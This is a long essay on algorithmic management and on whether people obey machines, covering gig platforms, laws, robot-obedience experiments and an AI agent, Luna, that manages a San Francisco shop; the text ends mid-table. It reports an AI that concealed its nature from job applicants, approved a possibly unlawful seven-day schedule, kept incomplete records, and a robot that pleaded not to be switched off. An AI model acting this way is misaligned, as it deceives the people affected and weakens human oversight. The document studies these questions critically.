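Few of these workers have conditions like those of an Uber driver. The Joint Research Centre classes only 2% of EU workers as fully "platformised", meaning that they are subject to all the main types of digital monitoring and algorithmic management in its classification. In the four European countries the OECD surveyed, 69% of firms had tools to instruct workers but only 35% had tools to evaluate them. In every country surveyed, tools for punishing poor work were rarer than tools for rewarding good work. Software therefore often gives the instructions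 while a human decides what happens to workers who ignore them.

### Why workers comply and how they resist

*Algorithms at Work*, a 2020 research review by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, identifies six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending actions, evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others.

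Restricting what workers know and recommending what they should do can produce the same behaviour for different reasons. When Uber hid the destination, a driver accepted rides without weighing their merits. To an observer this looks just like obedience, but she might have weighed them carefully if she had known where the passenger was going.

Some gig workers comply because they fear losing their accounts. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for Human Rights Watch, report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In the organization's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. People who have lost an account are probably more willing to answer such a survey, so the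 share of all platform workers who have been deactivated may be lower. Still, if drivers can lose their accounts without doing anything wrong, they have reason to be more cautious than the written rules require.

In *The Invisible Cage*, Hatim Rahman (2021) studied skilled freelancers on an online platform that rated them by a secret formula. Some experimented to find out what raised their scores, while others did less on the platform to protect the scores they had. Their choice depended on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had already fallen. The platform influenced them without ordering or persuading them, because they were trying to satisfy rules they could only guess at.

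Lindsey Cameron (2024) found more willing compliance in *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job*, a seven-year study of ride-hailing. The app gave drivers constant small, limited choices, such as whether to take a particular ride. Some drivers mostly followed its prompts, while others tried to outwit it. Both groups came to see themselves as skilful and in control, and kept driving. Cameron argues that these small choices produce consent to the work as a whole. Similarly, the men in Milgram's laboratory who secretly pressed the lowest switch defied the experimenter but did not walk out.

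Drivers also resist together. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington were switching off their apps at the same time. The apparent shortage pushed up the fare, and they logged back in to collect it. They gamed the system but still relied on the app to find them passengers.

Workers who join longer stoppages can lose work afterwards. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalized riders who missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. Its software gave them less access to later shifts. A human manager would have had to decide to punish a striker, but the software applied the same rule to riders who were on strike, ill or unreliable.

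### Authority, or pay and the threat of losing work

A paid worker can still be obeying an authority. On Simon's account, the clerk accepts a salary in return for following instructions within her zone of acceptance, and she earns the same whether she is told to fill binders or empty them. By contrast, a driver who knows the fare and destination, and can decline without penalty, is selling one ride at a time. She is not obeying Uber when she accepts a ride, just as a plumber is not obeying a customer when he agrees to do a job.

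Once a platform penalizes a driver for declining a trip, she is no longer free to choose. Her compliance then looks more like a response to coercion than obedience to authority. She may think Uber has no right to send her to a dangerous street at night and go anyway, because she has rent to pay.

When the screen shows an Amazon warehouse picker which bin to take an item from, she has no reason to prefer another bin, and it seems unlikely that fear makes her choose the right one. She probably follows the instruction because she accepts Amazon's authority to decide such things. But she may well object to picking 450 items an hour, because it hurts, and she probably keeps up the pace because of the threat of discipline.

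During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining people who missed speed requirements. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that, according to the Senate investigation, an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria found lower injury risks under both policies and recommended keeping them. Company leaders refused, saying that doing so might "negatively impact" productivity.

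If workers had kept up the pace because they thought Amazon was entitled to set it, suspending discipline should have made little difference. The lower injury risk suggests that workers slowed down, and the leaders' objection suggests that they expected slower work without the threat of discipline. But injuries are only an indirect measure of speed, and the pandemic changed much else in the warehouses.

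The best evidence about drivers comes from messages they could ignore without penalty, such as Uber's in-app map of areas where high demand had raised fares. Rosenblat and Stark found experienced drivers in online forums telling newcomers not to "chase the surge", because the higher fare had often gone by the time they arrived. These drivers treated the map as advice from a company with its own interests, and checked whether following it earned them more. But drivers who went where the map pointed had less reason to write about it, so the forums don't show how common they were.

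Ordinary observation can't settle why workers comply, because a scanner or an app records nearly everything they do. An experiment could separate the motives better. A company could tell a random group of workers that for one month it would not record whether they followed certain instructions, and have outside researchers observe them. The more compliance fell, the more it would seem to have depended on the threat of penalties rather than on authority or habit. The company could also have a human dispatcher send some of the same instructions, with the same pay and penalties, to see whether the apparent source affects compliance.

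On present evidence, the threat of losing work explains most of what drivers do against their own judgement and much of the pace of warehouse work. People are more likely to treat software as an authority in ordinary offices. In financial services, 34% of workers told Eurofound that a program allocates their tasks to a large or some extent. Many of them presumably do the next task on the screen the way the clerk fills binders. Researchers have studied these workers far less than drivers, perhaps because office workers have fewer grievances.

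Under either explanation, workers can comply without being persuaded. A company that controls drivers' accounts can direct much of what the drivers do even if they distrust everything it tells them.

### Laws on automated dismissal

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that anyone whose work a platform controls now counts as its employee by default, and a company that disagrees must prove otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can also contest other significant decisions and ask for a human to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

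Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. France's labour minister had said the country would be late. Germany had not published a draft, and Eurofound (2026) notes that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, passed a resolution in September asking the government for a bill.

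The directive does not cover ordinary warehouses. Workers there have to rely on the EU's general data protection law, which already bans purely automated decisions with serious effects. The Dutch authority fined Uber under that law.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on automated discipline in October 2025 but signed a new version, SB 947, in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely on it primarily, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. The employer must give the employee written notice, a description of the data used, and the name of someone who can explain the decision. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor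 laws in the US*, describes that week's laws as among the only protections of their kind in the United States.

The requirement to consult other information matters because a reviewer who sees only the software's decision may approve it automatically. Most of Hofling's nurses went to give the dose even though they had the label on the box in front of them.

These laws restrict how a company may punish workers but leave it largely free to decide what to tell them to do. Comparing countries where the directive's rules have started with countries where they haven't could therefore show why drivers comply. If drivers mainly fear deactivation, those in Estonia should start refusing more rides they consider unsafe, while those in countries without the new rules should not change their behavior. If drivers accept such rides because they think the platform is entitled to assign them, the law should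 make little difference.

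## Experiments in which a machine gives the instruction

Workers managed by software may lose income if they ignore it, but experimenters can remove that threat and change only who or what gives the instruction. The results so far conflict. In one large study, people followed a pointless rule from ChatGPT as often as the same rule from a person. In another study, participants were less willing to behave unethically for an AI supervisor than for a human one.

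### A rule that cost $1.20 to follow

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested 977 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button, and the participant kept the coins that were left. The screen also showed a minus sign, which turned into a plus sign after 12 seconds. Participants knew the sign would change, but not when. The rule they read was to press the button after it changed.

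Someone who pressed at once kept all 20 coins, worth $2.00. Someone who waited for the plus sign had at most 8 coins left, worth 80 cents, so following the rule cost $1.20. Breaking the rule hurt nobody and carried no penalty. It also saved no time, because everyone had to wait until the 20 seconds were up. Each participant's bonus came from one task picked at random from the coin task and three others. If each task was equally likely, following the rule cost 30 cents on average. Participants also received a fixed $2.29.

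The researchers told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 313 of them (64.3%) followed it. They told the other 490 that another American Prolific user had chosen it, and 313 of them (63.9%) followed it. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be up to about six percentage points in either direction. The researchers had expected people to obey the human more. People who liked AI were no more likely to follow ChatGPT's rule than people who disliked AI.

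Nobody gave the participants a reason for the rule, so persuasion is unlikely to explain why nearly two-thirds of them gave up money to follow it. Most did endorse obedience in general. When the researchers asked what people should do in situations like this one, participants typically said that people should always follow the rule, which doesn't show that they saw any merit in waiting for a plus sign.

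The comparison with a human is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The experiment shows that ChatGPT had as much authority as a stranger on Prolific, which may be none at all. In related work, the team used the same task and found similar compliance whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, a political opponent or an anonymous stranger. Participants may simply have been following a rule because researchers had put it on a screen.

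ChatGPT had a small part in the experiment. It did not invent the rule or communicate with the participants. The researchers had described the task to it 100 times and asked whether it would impose the rule, and it answered yes 45 times. Participants were much less likely to feel that the rule came from a real person when the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT, and they felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow Prolific user. Those who felt closer to whoever had set the rule were more willing to follow it when asked what they would do if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking it. But closeness did not reliably predict who followed the rule in the coins task.

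### Robots as experimenters and supervisors

Earlier researchers mostly used robots, which people usually obeyed less than they obeyed humans. In 2013 a team at the University of Manitoba had a small humanoid robot called Jim tell participants to change the extensions of computer files by hand. The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000, and when people wanted to stop, Jim urged them on with prods modelled on Milgram's. After 80 minutes, 46% were still working for the robot, compared with 86% for a human experimenter.

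The Manitoba team later repeated the task with other machines. When a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner gave the instructions, 38% of participants worked to the end, compared with 50% for a computer server with lights. Jim's humanlike appearance therefore did not make participants much more likely to obey.

Vice reports that participants complained to Jim more crudely than to the human, sometimes swearing, and that 76% considered him a legitimate authority. If 54% gave up early, at least 30% considered him legitimate and still stopped. They may have thought he had the right to run the experiment but not to keep them renaming files for more than an hour.

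In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), a human or a robot coach encouraged people to keep looking for targets in blurry radar images after they wanted to stop. Civilians continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 with a robot. Military cadets, who take orders every day, continued for about 28 minutes with a human and between 8 and 11 with a robot.

Unlike some other early experiments, one by Schneeberger and colleagues in 2019 found no difference between obedience to a machine and obedience to a human. The researchers asked people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% did all of them, whether the instructions came from an animated figure on a screen or from a human on a video call.

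Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, replaced the professor with a robot in the shortened version of Milgram's experiment, which ends at the tenth switch. Of the 20 people instructed by the robot, 18 pressed all ten switches, as did 18 of the 20 instructed by the professor. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

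With groups this small, the true obedience rate could be about 20 percentage points lower for the robot than for the professor, or 20 points higher. The procedure is also poorly suited to finding a difference because almost everyone obeys. An earlier Polish study with a human experimenter found the same 90% rate. A version that about half of the participants complete would leave more room for obedience to the robot to be lower or higher than obedience to the professor.

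Two years later the same group, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), returned to the file-renaming task in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* and found that 63% of people obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a human. According to SWPS University, where the experiment took place, people renamed an average of 355 files for the human, taking 23 seconds per file, and 224 for the robot, taking 82. The 82-second average can't describe a typical participant, since 224 files at that speed would take five hours. A few people who nearly stopped working probably pulled the average up.

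The slow work still suggests that some people stayed at the desk without trying hard, much as some of Milgram's participants secretly pressed the lowest switch. A count of those who stayed to the end would therefore overstate the robot's authority.

### Instructions to do something wrong

In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total and consistently found that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The difference remained in the fourth experiment, which attached money to participants' decisions. The difference depended on participants' age and on how readily they usually comply without objecting.

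Lanz and his colleagues attribute the gap partly to perceived mind, the extent to which people believe that whoever instructs them can think, feel and intend things. In the first experiment, differences in perceived mind helped explain the lower compliance with the AI. But people who see little mind in a machine may also distrust it or know less about it, and a correlation can't show which of these matters. The researchers therefore varied perceived mind directly, first between two AI supervisors and then between two human ones.

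*Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) found that people followed moral advice less when it came from an AI supervisor than from a human one, apparently because they worried less about being judged by the AI. This counts against the idea that people might resist an AI's unethical orders because they take more moral responsibility for themselves when no human is in charge. If that were the reason, they should be at least as willing to follow an AI that urges them to behave well. An AI supervisor seems to have less influence over people's moral conduct, whether it urges them to behave well or badly.

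Xu and colleagues also found that people followed the advice more when the AI seemed more human. If that holds for orders too, a company could weaken its employees' resistance to a wrongful instruction by giving its software a name and a friendly manner.

*When Humans Obey AI*, the newest of these papers, describes six studies with 972 people that developed a ten-item questionnaire, the Obedience to AI Scale. Some items measure whether a person considers AI systems legitimate authorities, and others how readily the person defers to them. In the sixth study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o conducted the experiment and told participants to cheat in a die-rolling task. People with higher scores on the scale cheated more.

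This result shows that the questionnaire predicts behaviour, but not that the chatbot caused anyone to cheat. High scorers also tended to be less agreeable and to score higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, so some of them might have cheated without encouragement. People usually earn more in such tasks by reporting better rolls than they got, and an instruction to cheat gives those who already want to a convenient excuse. In contrast, the people who followed ChatGPT's rule about the coins lost money. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare these participants with people who received no instruction and with people told to cheat by a human.

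People do not always follow instructions to cheat from other humans either. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, human agents often refused requests to cheat fully and reported honestly instead, even though they could earn money by complying.

Advice can also lead people to cheat, but it works differently from an instruction. The Decoder describes an experiment with GPT-2, an old language model. Pairs of people earned money if they reported rolling the same number, and some first read advice from a human or from GPT-2. People who read advice encouraging them to cheat did so more, even if they knew that software had written it. The advice may have given them an argument for cheating or made it seem acceptable. Either could happen without the reader thinking that GPT-2 had a right to give orders, so the experiment is better evidence about persuasion than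 about authority.

### Whose authority the machine carries

A participant who takes orders from a robot in a laboratory knows that people put it there. The university owns the robot and recruited the participant, and researchers are probably watching. In the Polish shock experiment, the psychologists wrote the script that the robot followed. In the first Manitoba study, someone in another room controlled Jim's speech and gestures, and Vice reports that some participants realized this.

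Milgram's participants were much more willing to obey an ordinary man once the experimenter had put him in charge, and the robot in the Polish experiment may likewise have got its authority from the psychologists. If Himma is right that only rational beings can issue authoritative directives, the robot had no authority of its own, and everyone who pressed the tenth switch was obeying the psychologists.

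In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues want to design a robot that seems capable enough to command respect on its own, without people attributing its authority to a person or organization behind it. This is hard to test in a university building. In a 2018 experiment, about 60% of people complied with a robot that blocked an exit. Nobody had told them whether it had any right to be there, but they could easily have assumed that whoever ran the building had posted it, as passers-by may have assumed about Bickman's guard.

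A team from Israel approached the problem from another direction by letting a robot act after the experiment was apparently over. 

In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants finished a computer task and heard that the experiment was complete. While they waited for their course credits, a robotic serving table rolled in with a tablet displaying an invitation to answer a 300-question survey. More people complied when the robot was 95 cm tall than when it was 132 cm tall, whereas taller humans tend to get more compliance. The effect of height suggests that the robot's influence did not come entirely from the laboratory setting. But the survey was voluntary, so people may have been doing a small robot a favour rather than obeying it.

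In one experiment, a robot asked participants not to switch it off, contradicting what the experimenter had told them at the start, and 33% left it on. Some of them may have felt sorry for it. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) reviews other work with mixed results. In one study, people were more likely to comply with a robot that they thought had more authority than the experimenter. In another, they were reluctant to accept punishments from a robot.

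An official role can reduce a robot's influence. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Toronto, the humanoid robot Pepper suggested answers to memory and attention tasks. For some participants, Pepper was the experimenter and controlled rewards and penalties, and for others it was only a helper. It changed people's answers less often when it was in charge. Shane Saunderson, one of the researchers, suggests in the university's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* that people found it hard to see a robot as a legitimate authority. However, Pepper gave suggestions rather than orders, and someone can reject a supervisor's answer to a memory question while still accepting the supervisor's right to set the task.

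The most direct evidence on legitimacy comes from *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports three online experiments with 431 people. In each, either a robot or a human controlled a joint decision and the bonuses. The first two experiments also varied whether the leader seemed to deserve the role, by changing how competent it was or how fairly it had been selected. People complied more with a robot whose power seemed legitimate than with one whose power didn't. Control over the bonuses can't explain this difference, because the robot had it in both cases.

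In the third experiment, Cao and colleagues gave no such cues. Participants considered the robot leader less legitimate than the human one, and this accounted statistically for their lower compliance. The team was simulated and the robot existed only on a screen, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a workplace. But an employer could provide both kinds of justification by announcing why it chose the system and how well the system performs. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), in which the Manitoba researchers discuss their work, had asked whether a robot would have any actual authority if its superiors made it a manager. The 2026 results suggest that the answer depends partly on how those superiors explain the appointment.

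### Why the results conflict

Five of these experiments report the share of people who obeyed a machine and the share who obeyed a human in the same task.

| Experiment | Instruction | Obeyed the machine | Obeyed the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manitoba, 2013 | Keep renaming files | 46% | 86% |
| Schneeberger and colleagues, 2019 | Do 18 embarrassing things | About 45% | About 45% |
| Grzyb and colleagues, 2023 | Give shocks up to the tenth switch | 90% | 90% |
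| Maj and colleagues, 2025 | Keep renaming files | 63% | 75% |
| Suri and colleagues, 2026 | Wait for a plus sign | 64.3% | 63.9% |

One possible explanation is that people accept harmless rules from a machine but not unethical orders. This would reconcile the coins task with the results of Lanz and colleagues. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) also fits this explanation. It reports five studies in which people rated AI above humans for upholding moral rules that someone else had set. Participants thought an AI had no ulterior motives. Earlier research had found that people dislike AI making moral decisions itself. However, these findings concern opinions about AI, and people's opinions have been a poor guide to their obedience since Milgram's first survey.

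The results in the table do not divide simply into harmless and harmful instructions. People were less willing to rename files, a harmless task, for a robot than for a person, but the robot and the professor got the same result when the instruction was to give shocks. The shock experiment was too small to settle the matter.

The human institution behind the machine could explain why people obeyed the Polish robot and followed ChatGPT's rule. It can't explain the whole pattern, because people obeyed the Manitoba robot much less than they obeyed a human, even though the robot also had a university behind it.

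The difference between hypothetical and real decisions explains less than it might seem to. Suri and colleagues paid people according to what they did, but Lanz and colleagues also did this in their fourth experiment and still found more resistance to the AI. People who only imagine an unethical order probably overestimate how often they would refuse, as Hofling's nurses did. That would lower the obedience figures for both human and AI supervisors, but would not necessarily create a gap between them.

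The age of the systems also cannot explain the whole gap. Lanz and colleagues published their paper in March 2023, so they must have designed most of their work before many people had used ChatGPT. The early robots could do little more than recite a script. But Maj and colleagues still found a gap in 2025, and so did Cao and colleagues in 2026. Neither study tested a supervisor that could answer objections as well as current language models can, so if the gap depends on conversation, it might have narrowed since.

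The presence of a human supervisor may matter more than any of these. The largest gaps appeared when people had to keep up a boring task while someone urged them on. Giving up in front of a person is embarrassing, and Xu and colleagues found that people worry less about an AI's judgment. In the coins task, nobody was watching either group, so a human had no such advantage over ChatGPT. The embarrassing tasks fit this explanation poorly, because a human on a video call could watch and still did no better than the animated figure. Perhaps the embarrassment of being watched galloping like a horse offset the pressure to avoid the instructor's disapproval.

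### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would take place in a real temporary job, with a trained person or a current language model supervising each worker through the same chat window. The company would guarantee every worker's pay, whatever they did. The supervisor would give some workers a harmless but pointless instruction, such as retyping dates in another format, and others a wrongful one, such as deleting customers' safety complaints. The researchers would invent the complaints so that nobody came to harm.

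If people object specifically to unethical orders from a machine, they should obey the AI as often as the human with the dates but less often with the complaints. If they find machines less legitimate in general, they should obey the AI less often with both. Assuming about 60% of people comply, the researchers would need about 750 people in each of the four groups, or 3,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the human and the AI that is ten percentage points wider for the wrongful instruction.

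The company could test where the AI supervisor's authority comes from by telling half of the workers that the supervisor speaks for the company, and the other half that it only passes on work and has no right to add its own instructions. If compliance with the AI were much lower in the second group, most of its authority would have come from the company. The company would need to make the same two announcements about the human supervisor, because workers might also stop obeying a person who lacked the company's backing.

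A smaller follow-up could test the effect of being watched by having the human and AI supervisors give the same instructions over video, with the AI appearing as an animated face. If video increased obedience to the human much more than obedience to the AI, fear of a person's disapproval would explain much of the gap in the robot experiments.

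## A shop whose manager is an AI system

Robots and chatbots in experiments usually give people instructions for no more than an hour or two. Since April 2026, a few people who work at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, have had an AI system as their everyday manager. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games. The manager, Luna, is an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's model Claude. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened the shop to see what such an agent would do with money and employees.

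### What Luna controls

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent says it controls things including the bank account, purchasing, staff schedules, email and Slack. It says it has approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone. For physical tasks it turns to the staff or to "the Board", apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs.

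Those people kept the legal responsibilities. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the lab's assurance that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." Luna can recommend dismissing someone, but the lab reviews the recommendation and carries out any dismissal. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, has said that the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

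The founders did not expect to make money and have not made any. By August the shop's balance had fallen to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

### How it hired

Luna advertised the jobs on the website Indeed and interviewed applicants by telephone. It made some of them an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience, so it did not simply hire AI enthusiasts.

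Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. The Next Web quotes its reason, that saying so in a job listing would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants before they even read the role", though this was a guess. An applicant who finds out late has already put time into the application and may find it harder to withdraw, much as people who had answered a few survey questions were more willing to let strangers search their cupboards.

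Unlike the criminals who impersonate executives, Luna did hold the position it claimed, and hid only that it was software. An applicant who learned this after the interview still had a genuine job offer from a real company.

### How the staff responded

Luna mostly asked its staff to do routine work. They opened the shop, looked after the stock and served customers. When Luna lost the rota the day after the opening, it emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It once ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and had the surplus 999 put on the shop floor, presumably by a person.

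In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy two mugs. Customers normally pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they want, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken. A shop assistant who turns away a paying customer is following a restriction at the expense of its purpose, though this one may have had no way to record a sale.

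One employee, who had worked there part-time since the opening, told Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". It bothered him that Luna did not run the shop profitably, but he apparently kept following its plans anyway, as the clerk keeps filling binders.

InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026) relays a less contented remark from an interview in TIME magazine, in which a worker called the arrangement nauseating and said he was there because he needed a job. With so few employees, both remarks may come from the same man, since someone can find a job easy and still dislike what it stands for. Needing the wage is also a reason to follow Luna's instructions, and it has little to do with Luna's right to give them.

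The staff also influenced Luna, which gave them nearly everything they asked for. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, reports that Luna and a second AI manager in Stockholm approved all 26 leave requests they received. One San Francisco employee wanted a day off for a friend's graduation. Nobody could cover the shift, and the employee began to think it would be better to come in, but Luna insisted on the day off and the shop stayed closed.

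Another employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna asked a few questions and agreed, although working seven days in a row may break California labour law. People at Andon Labs stopped it. When they later put the same request to several models, the models refused in about two-thirds of the 21 runs. They refused because the employee would get tired, not because of the law.

### The dismissal in August

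One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. One day, when the worker was alone on duty, the shop opened 68 minutes late. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) also reports that Luna agreed to the worker's request to buy snacks on the company card, then withdrew permission, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a trip to a store when nobody else was there to watch the shop, and Luna replied "STOP".

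Before hiring anyone, Luna wrote a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. It then lost track of the handbook. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit".

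Accounts differ on whether Luna had already warned the worker. The Next Web and Ynetnews both report months of escalating warnings and extra training. But according to TechFeed's summary of a report in The Decoder, the company's logs show that Luna had recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and said nothing about the other 11. Even after rereading the handbook, Luna proposed nothing stronger than a verbal warning, which would be odd if it had already been issuing warnings for months.

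Someone at the lab then told Luna that people there had already held several formal talks with the worker, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning followed by a two-week improvement plan. Andon Labs chose dismissal. Luna had suggested a short, respectful conversation in person, so a human delivered the news.

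The human review was not much of a check on Luna. The people who approved the recommendation had also raised the question, phrased it in a way that hinted at the answer, and supplied the fact that changed Luna's response. Barmann thought the humans seemed to have led Luna to its decision. Laws that require a person to review automated dismissals, like the one California passed a month later, are meant for the opposite case, in which software proposes a dismissal and a busy manager signs it.

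Andon Labs announced on 14 August that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The claim depends on what counts as a boss. Amazon's software was generating dismissals for low productivity by 2019, but it applied a formula, whereas Luna read a worker's history, weighed it against a rule and considered how to tell the worker.

### The same case with other models

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. More capable models recommended it more consistently. In a separate test, the much older GPT-4o, which had a reputation for flattering its users, recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

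Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommended dismissal half the time would still do so three times in a row in one case out of eight. As far as the published accounts show, the replays also tested only what a model decides once someone presents it with the case. Luna's problem was that it did nothing in the earlier weeks, when nobody had asked it about the case.

The models were less careful about choosing a replacement. One applicant had missed the first interview and sent a CV that listed more than 15 jobs in a single block of text. Luna recommended hiring this person, and so did all 21 replays. After Andon Labs reminded the models how the last employee had turned out, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's referees, but it arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the applicant. Andon Labs finally insisted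 on at least one confirmed reference, and the applicant did not get the job.

Petersson has warned that companies are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The replays give some evidence that newer models are readier to dismiss people. But this worker had arrived late 17 times, which is a strong case for dismissal, and Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. The newer models' decisions may therefore reflect better judgement rather than ruthlessness. To find out which, Andon Labs would need to replay cases in which the worker deserved to stay.

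Luna's model has changed over the year. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) identified it as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, and most accounts of the dismissal name Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published in December, shows Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen. Conclusions about Luna's leniency may therefore apply only to the models it ran on that spring and summer.

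### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Mona advertised for baristas, interviewed them and now sends them instructions on Slack, often outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces. It offered one candidate more pay than the candidate had asked for, and gave raises to baristas who requested them before starting work. The café nevertheless passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to Lichtenberg.

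Since Mona and Luna run on different companies' models, their leniency is probably not specific to Claude. It may partly result from Andon Labs' instructions, though. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the lab told Mona to run the café profitably but also to be friendly and easygoing.

The baristas knew far more about running a kitchen than Mona did. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed its stranger purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

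Hofling's nurses could believe that a doctor's dose was safe because doctors know about drugs. Nobody at the café could have trusted Mona's judgement about eggs in that way. The baristas corrected and mocked Mona but kept working for it. Its position gave it some practical authority over them, even though it had hardly any theoretical authority.

### Whose authority the staff accepted

Luna and Mona had that position because Andon Labs had given it to them. The company signed the lease, paid the wages and told the staff who their manager was. Without that backing, Luna would have had no more right to set anyone's shifts than a customer. But nobody has tested this at the shop, for example by telling the staff that Luna no longer speaks for Andon Labs while leaving their pay unchanged.

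The dismissed worker's case shows how weak such authority can be when the holder doesn't enforce it. Luna was entitled to refuse the snacks and forbid the trip, and it did both, but nothing happened when the worker ignored it. The formal warnings came from humans. The worker may have concluded that Luna's instructions were optional and that only the people behind it mattered, which was reasonable until August. The other shop workers were also lightly supervised, so their cooperation can't have depended much on fear of Luna. Habit, wages and ordinary willingness to do a job explain it well enough.

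Luna did not need to be persuasive to get shelves stocked. It lacked a reliable memory and the initiative to enforce its own rules, and better software could provide both without making it more persuasive.

No one knows how far Luna's authority would extend. The shop has had only a handful of employees, all of whom chose to take the job, and researchers and visiting journalists observe it. An employee who disliked an instruction could appeal to humans who had promised to overrule Luna if it went wrong. No published account describes Luna telling a worker to harm or deceive anyone. The closest it came to a harmful order was the month without a day off, which the worker had suggested.

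## How an AI system could hold institutional authority over people

Luna could set a shop assistant's hours because Andon Labs had made it the manager. Larger institutions can put software in a similar position, often without calling it a manager or telling people that they are following its instructions.

| Route | Example | Who grants the authority | Who can withdraw it | Does the person obeying know a machine is the source? |
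|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisory post in a firm | Luna at Andon Market | The company | The company | Usually, though Luna told some applicants only if they asked |
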